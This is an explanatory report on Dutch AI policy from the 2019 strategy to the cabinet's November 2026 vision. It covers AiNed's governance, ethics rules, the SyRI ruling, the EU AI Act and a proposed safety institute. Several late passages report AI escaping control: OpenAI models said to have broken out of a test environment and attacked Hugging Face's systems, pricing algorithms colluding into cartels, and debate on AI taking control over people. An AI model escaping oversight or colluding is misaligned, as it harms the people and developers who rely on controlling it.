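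The programme started slowly. The application described a first phase of two years, but RVO approved the grant for managing it only in June 2022, more than a year after the cabinet's decision. The committee had planned to review the conditional money after one year of progress and did so in 2024. RVO scheduled a mid-term evaluation for mid-2025 and a final one within six months of the programme's end, but did not set an end date. AiNed was still running in 2025.

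### Who decides which projects get money

The coalition had a stake in these decisions. It had pressed for public investment in AI since 2019 and then applied for AiNed together with the economic affairs ministry. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds also relied on data from TNO to show how widely AI could be used, and TNO's Peter Werkhoven sat on the coalition's Strategy Team.

There is little sign that this gave the coalition control over the outcome. The committee also consulted CPB, SEO and others, and it refused €156 million of the €345 million requested, including most of the money for networks. It is harder to tell who influenced the spending afterwards.

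In 2021 the committee insisted on a separate AiNed foundation with a board independent of the coalition. It was mainly concerned about focus, and thought a programme backed by more than 400 organisations needed a board willing to make choices and end projects that failed. It rejected an alternative that left most of the steering to ministries. The research council NWO, by contrast, warned that a small board with sole power to appoint the assessors could make the programme less open. By 2022 the committee was satisfied with the arrangements.

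RVO gave the foundation up to €3.3 million to manage the programme from January 2022 to the end of 2024. According to du Chatenier and Netten, the foundation set goals and milestones, followed the projects' progress, collected recommendations from the sector and helped prepare calls for proposals, including the entry conditions and assessment criteria. It does not award the grants itself. Public bodies with the legal power to do so then ran the schemes, using instruments of the economic affairs ministry and NWO.

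This division prevents the foundation from simply choosing a coalition member's project. It does not remove the foundation's influence, since whoever helps write the criteria can affect who has a good chance of meeting them. RVO therefore attached several conditions to the management grant:

- The foundation had to avoid conflicts of interest and could not give companies a privileged position.
- Everyone had to have free and equal access to the results of its subsidised work.
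- It had to hire contractors on transparent criteria and at market rates.
- It had to report every year and cooperate with audits and evaluations.

The foundation's independence was partly a matter of legal form, because the people involved were less separate than the organisations. RVO addressed its decision to Inald Lagendijk at the foundation, a former member of the Taskforce AI. He was not on the coalition's later Strategy Team, though, and a country the size of the Netherlands has a limited number of people with his experience.

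That legal separation ended with the 2025 merger, which took effect the day after the period covered by the management grant. The cabinet had settled the fund's awards the previous summer, so the merger could no longer affect them. But the merger put the programme's management in the same organisation as a membership network whose participants can apply for the programme's grants, which the committee had wanted to avoid in 2021. This makes it more important that RVO and NWO keep the final say over applications, and that any new management grant carries the same conditions as the old one.

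## How did the plan treat ethics and safety, and what has Dutch policy added since?

In 2019 the Dutch government relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary guidelines to keep AI ethical. It took safety to mean mostly protection against hackers, hostile states and unlawful weapons. The EU has since passed binding rules for AI, and Dutch ministers now openly discuss AI that outperforms people. The cabinet's vision of November 2026 still does not create a body for AI safety, although the cabinet is looking into creating one.

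### Existing law first

In SAPAI's third track, the Dutch government started from laws that already applied to AI. Under the EU's data protection regulation, organisations that profile people and make automated decisions about them must inform them and explain the logic involved. Equal treatment law forbids discrimination by an algorithm as well as by a person. Under consumer law, sellers are responsible for what they tell customers and for any extra expectations their algorithms create.

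Beyond the law, the government wanted companies to follow ethical guidelines from a 52-person expert group set up by the European Commission. The guidelines have seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and security, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. They were voluntary, and the government at first left the market to decide how to apply them. If companies did not take enough responsibility, it could consider further legislation, perhaps for specific sectors. Finance already had such rules, under which firms that trade with algorithms must assess them every year and a person must be able to switch off one that malfunctions.

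The government did not explain how it would decide that companies had fallen short, or when it would check. It had some reason to wait, since standards and audits for AI were new. The interior ministry wrote in the companion letter on public values and human rights that it was too early to judge whether these standards and audits worked, let alone make them compulsory (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2019).

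The government also set conditions for its own use of AI, which could restrict people's fundamental rights only under a law that was clear and verifiable, had a legitimate and proportionate purpose, and protected people against arbitrary use.

### What "controllable" AI meant

The government wanted AI to be "controllable" if it had legal consequences, a major impact on people or society, or little room for human intervention. The English word is misleading. The Dutch *controleerbaar* means that someone can check a thing, and a chart in the English translation of SAPAI uses "auditable" instead. The government was mainly concerned with whether people could check and challenge a decision. It listed several ways to make this possible:

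- **Disclosure:** telling people that AI helped to make a decision
- **Procedures:** making clear who developed the system, who can intervene, who is responsible for errors and how to challenge a result
- **Technical transparency:** giving access to the training data, model and source code
- **Explanation:** describing in plain language how the whole system works or why it produced a particular result

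Testers can explain a whole system by changing the input slightly and seeing whether the output changes logically. For a single result, they can work out which input would have led to a different result. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €300 a month higher.

The government acknowledged that full transparency could reveal trade secrets or personal data and help people manipulate a system. Some AI techniques were also very hard to explain. In 2019, disclosure and clear procedures were realistic for almost any system, but explaining a system well often still required new research.

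The plan's actions on ethics and safety were modest. The interior ministry started a €2.3 million research call on explainable and responsible AI, about 5% of the government's estimate of its annual spending on AI research and innovation. It also encouraged public bodies to use AI impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's risks, and set up the transparency lab for government bodies. The government planned to study whether regulators could supervise algorithms properly and whether there were gaps between their responsibilities.

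More practically, the labour inspectorate planned to run an algorithm on every job advertisement from 2018 to find age discrimination. This would help enforce existing law, but it would not test the recruitment algorithms that employers were using.

### Safety mostly meant security

Dutch uses one word, *veiligheid*, for both safety and security, and SAPAI's section on the subject is almost entirely about security. The government was worried about:

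- cyberattacks, including malware that finds weaknesses by itself and changes form to avoid detection
- hostile parties taking control of autonomous vehicles, logistics systems or vital infrastructure
- espionage and manipulation, helped by detailed personal profiles and realistic fake text, sound and video
- dependence on technology from countries with offensive cyber programmes against Dutch interests
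- autonomous weapons that people did not sufficiently control

On weapons, the government wanted an international framework of standards. It wrote that countries in the UN talks agreed that autonomous weapons should remain under "meaningful human control". The section lists only two actions, a study of how AI affects national security and a study of using new technology for cyber defence.

The government did not discuss AI systems escaping their developers' control in the third track. It came closest in the part on competition, where it warned that pricing algorithms might one day form cartels entirely by themselves. In the safety section, it warned of takeovers only by people with hostile intentions.

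The companion letter suggests why. The interior ministry distinguished narrow AI, which performs one task such as recognising images, from artificial general intelligence, which could perform many kinds of task. It wrote that general intelligence existed only in theory and that experts disagreed strongly about whether and when anyone would build it, so the letter covered only narrow AI. But this disagreement could equally have been a reason to fund some early research. SAPAI already included government funding for a study of the risks of decision-making algorithms over the next five to ten years.

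The risks listed in the letter concern individual rights: discrimination, privacy, free expression, human dignity, personal autonomy and a fair trial. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties admitted that government policies overlapped or were fragmented, and promised a platform to coordinate them. The ministry thought "human-centred AI" was still too abstract for developers to use, so it would work out design principles, beginning with non-discrimination. Its case for ethics was partly economic, since it hoped human-centred AI would become an important export, as wind and solar technology had.

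### The SyRI judgment

The ministry had listed the choice between protecting privacy and preventing fraud among the dilemmas of AI. Four months later, a court ruled on SyRI ("system risk indication"), a system that involved this choice. SyRI let public bodies combine data about people's benefits, taxes, housing and other matters. A risk model then flagged people whom officials might investigate for fraud. Civil-society groups had sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV had joined the case.

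On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but they found that the law did not strike a fair balance between this aim and people's privacy.

The judges objected mainly to secrecy. The state had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used, so the court could not check how SyRI worked and people could not properly defend themselves. Officials had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and without more information the judges could not rule out discrimination. The state did not appeal.

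The case partly supports the government's reliance on existing law, since a human rights treaty from 1950 was enough to stop SyRI. But the system had had a legal basis since 2014, and ending it took a lawsuit. SyRI also failed the conditions that the government had set in SAPAI for its own use of AI. The Netherlands already had the right principles in this case, but no one had the power and information to check early on whether public bodies were following them.

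### The WRR's advice

Under SAPAI, the government commissioned the WRR, its independent advisory council, to study AI's impact on public values. In its November 2021 report, *Opgave AI*, the WRR called AI a "system technology" that would change the whole of society, as electricity had. The Taskforce AI had made a similar comparison in 2019, but drew mainly economic conclusions from it.

The WRR set out five tasks for society:

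- giving people a realistic understanding of AI
- making the technology work in each practical setting
- involving citizens and civil-society groups
- regulating it
- deciding on the country's international position

Its recommendations included registers of the algorithms in use, more support for civil-society groups, laws on surveillance and the concentration of data, and an AI coordination centre with strong political backing.

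In its 2022 reply, the cabinet accepted the description of AI as a system technology. It took up some of the practical advice, but the nearest thing to the coordination centre was a new department at the data protection authority, which coordinated the supervision of algorithms from January 2023, a narrower task than coordinating AI policy as a whole.

The government also opened a public algorithm register. Willemijn Aerdts (2026), state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty, told parliament in June 2026 that people can look up which algorithms public bodies use and for what purpose. An independent audit body was checking whether the information was clear and complete enough. A register makes it harder for public bodies to use a system like SyRI unnoticed, though an entry does not necessarily show how a risk model works.

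### How an ELSA lab works

One of the coalition's ELSA labs, ELSA Lab Defence, studies the military use of AI. Its partners include TNO, Delft University of Technology and Leiden University. They study the ethical, legal and social problems of specific applications, such as partly autonomous robots or software that helps commanders make decisions. They also examine what military staff and the public think of these uses.

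This approach can make a phrase such as "meaningful human control" more precise. For a robot, for example, researchers can ask who can stop it, how much time that person has, and what they need to know first. But a lab only advises, so the defence ministry decides whether to use its findings.

In 2024 the National Growth Fund's advisory committee remarked that AiNed's plans for the labs leaned towards legal questions at the expense of ethical and social ones. This focus is understandable when organisations are preparing for new EU rules, but patients, workers or soldiers may not accept a system even if it is legal.

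### From voluntary guidelines to the EU AI Act

In January 2024 the government published a separate vision on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI*, Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and Dijkgraaf (2024) explained the vision to parliament on behalf of three ministries. The 2019 definition of narrow AI as software for one task had become much less useful because chatbots could now write, translate and program.

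The EU AI Act replaced much of the voluntary approach. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others, such as systems that select job applicants. It also regulates general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most powerful ones, judged partly by the computing power used in training, must assess and reduce their models' "systemic risks". In a December 2025 letter on AI in foreign policy, the Dutch government said it was working on "effective, proportionate" legislation at national and EU level.

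In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development. Aerdts replied that AI would outperform many people at more and more tasks, and that the cabinet was not planning for a single scenario but would follow developments and adjust its policy. Aerdts called the AI Act the most important framework for regulation, and said the Act set no threshold for banning development.

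In September, senator Nicolaï (2026) of the Party for the Animals asked whether the security services still stood by their December 2024 analysis. They had concluded that AI gaining control over people was not yet a threat to national security, and that the chance of this was "very small". After that analysis, OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

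Earlier that month, Chris Stoffer, an MP for the Christian party SGP, had asked about warnings from Anthropic employees, one of whom thought AI might wipe out humanity. Aerdts (2026) answered on 26 October, also on behalf of the justice minister, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*. The cabinet opposed a ban on superintelligent AI but did not rule out that rapid progress could eventually seriously disrupt society, according to Cedar News' *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026), published the same day.

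### The vision of November 2026

On 6 November Aerdts sent parliament a 28-page letter titled *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and subtitled "choosing AI for everyone". The cabinet wrote that AI could profoundly change society, the economy, work, government and national security, and was already doing so. It also wrote that its choices now would determine how much influence the Netherlands kept over the technology.

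According to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), the cabinet's main aims are to develop and use AI responsibly, to secure access to advanced technology without depending on a few foreign companies, and to steer the transition in line with public values. It wants to focus on healthcare, energy, food, security and high tech. It also plans a digital marketplace for proven AI applications and more joint purchasing by public bodies.

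International cooperation is a large part of the plan. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the cabinet wants to work with other EU countries and with Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The cabinet has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and computing power, so it is spreading its dependence on others more than ending it.

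The cabinet is considering an AI safety institute modelled on the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. An advisory report is due in December 2026. Prime Minister Rob Jetten backed the idea in September after Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, proposed it. Jetten would prefer to set it up with countries such as France, Britain and Germany, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026).

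It is not yet clear what such an institute would do. IO+ mentions emerging risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation, which the government had already named in 2019. The AI Deltaplan, published in November 2025, proposed an institute to inform politicians about AI's effects on society. Testing whether a model can evade its developers' control would require different staff and much more computing power than that, as well as access to foreign companies' models.

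| Subject | 2019 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | General intelligence "only in theory" | AI already changing society; safety institute under consideration |
| Rules for companies | Existing law and voluntary EU guidelines | Binding EU AI Act |
| Action on safety | Two studies | Programme for digital resilience; advice on an institute |
| Foreign dependence | A reason to speed up | A main subject, with named partner countries |
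| Money | Mostly existing schemes | €120 million for an EU project |
| The public | Free online course and dialogue | Online consultation in 2027 and 2028 |

### Objections to the vision

The €120 million is the only funding figure in the vision, and the cabinet had already set it aside in September, Gore-Langton reported. It pays for Dutch participation in a European AI project, not for a safety institute. Dassen called the vision "a toothless tiger" and said AI could not be a top priority without a budget. The cabinet partly conceded the point by writing that infrastructure, talent and research needed more "targeted and structural investment", but it gave no amounts.

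In June Aerdts told parliament that the national budget contained no money for carrying out the AI Deltaplan. *Aerdts moet ambities NDS bijstellen* (van Trigt, 2026) reported that in September Aerdts had to scale back the government's digitalisation strategy because there was no extra funding.

The cabinet has promised to present its plans for computing power and data centres in the first quarter of 2027. It has not yet given details of a planned "media pact", which would cover AI's use of journalism, among other things. Another government may have to finish this work, since NPO Radio 1's *We zitten aan het Amerikaanse AI-infuus* described the Jetten cabinet as close to collapse.

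The ZZD-coalitie, a campaign group for careful and caring digitalisation, objected to the vision's whole direction. It argued that the policy had been shaped by a narrow set of interests, including those behind the AI Deltaplan, and that Aerdts had ignored public concern about very large data centres such as Microsoft's in Sloterdijk, Amsterdam. It also said the cabinet assumed that more AI was desirable without properly examining who would benefit or whether the benefits outweighed the environmental and social harm. The year before, the group and more than 700 citizens and experts had called for public AI infrastructure and citizens' councils.

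Seven hundred signatures are not evidence of what most Dutch people think. The ministry's contact with the institute behind the Deltaplan does not by itself prove that the institute dictated the vision. The group's complaint about timing is stronger, because the cabinet will let people comment online on AI's opportunities and limits in 2027 and 2028, after it has chosen its aims and priority sectors. The consultation could still affect the data centre plans, but only if the cabinet waits for the results before making its main decisions on them.
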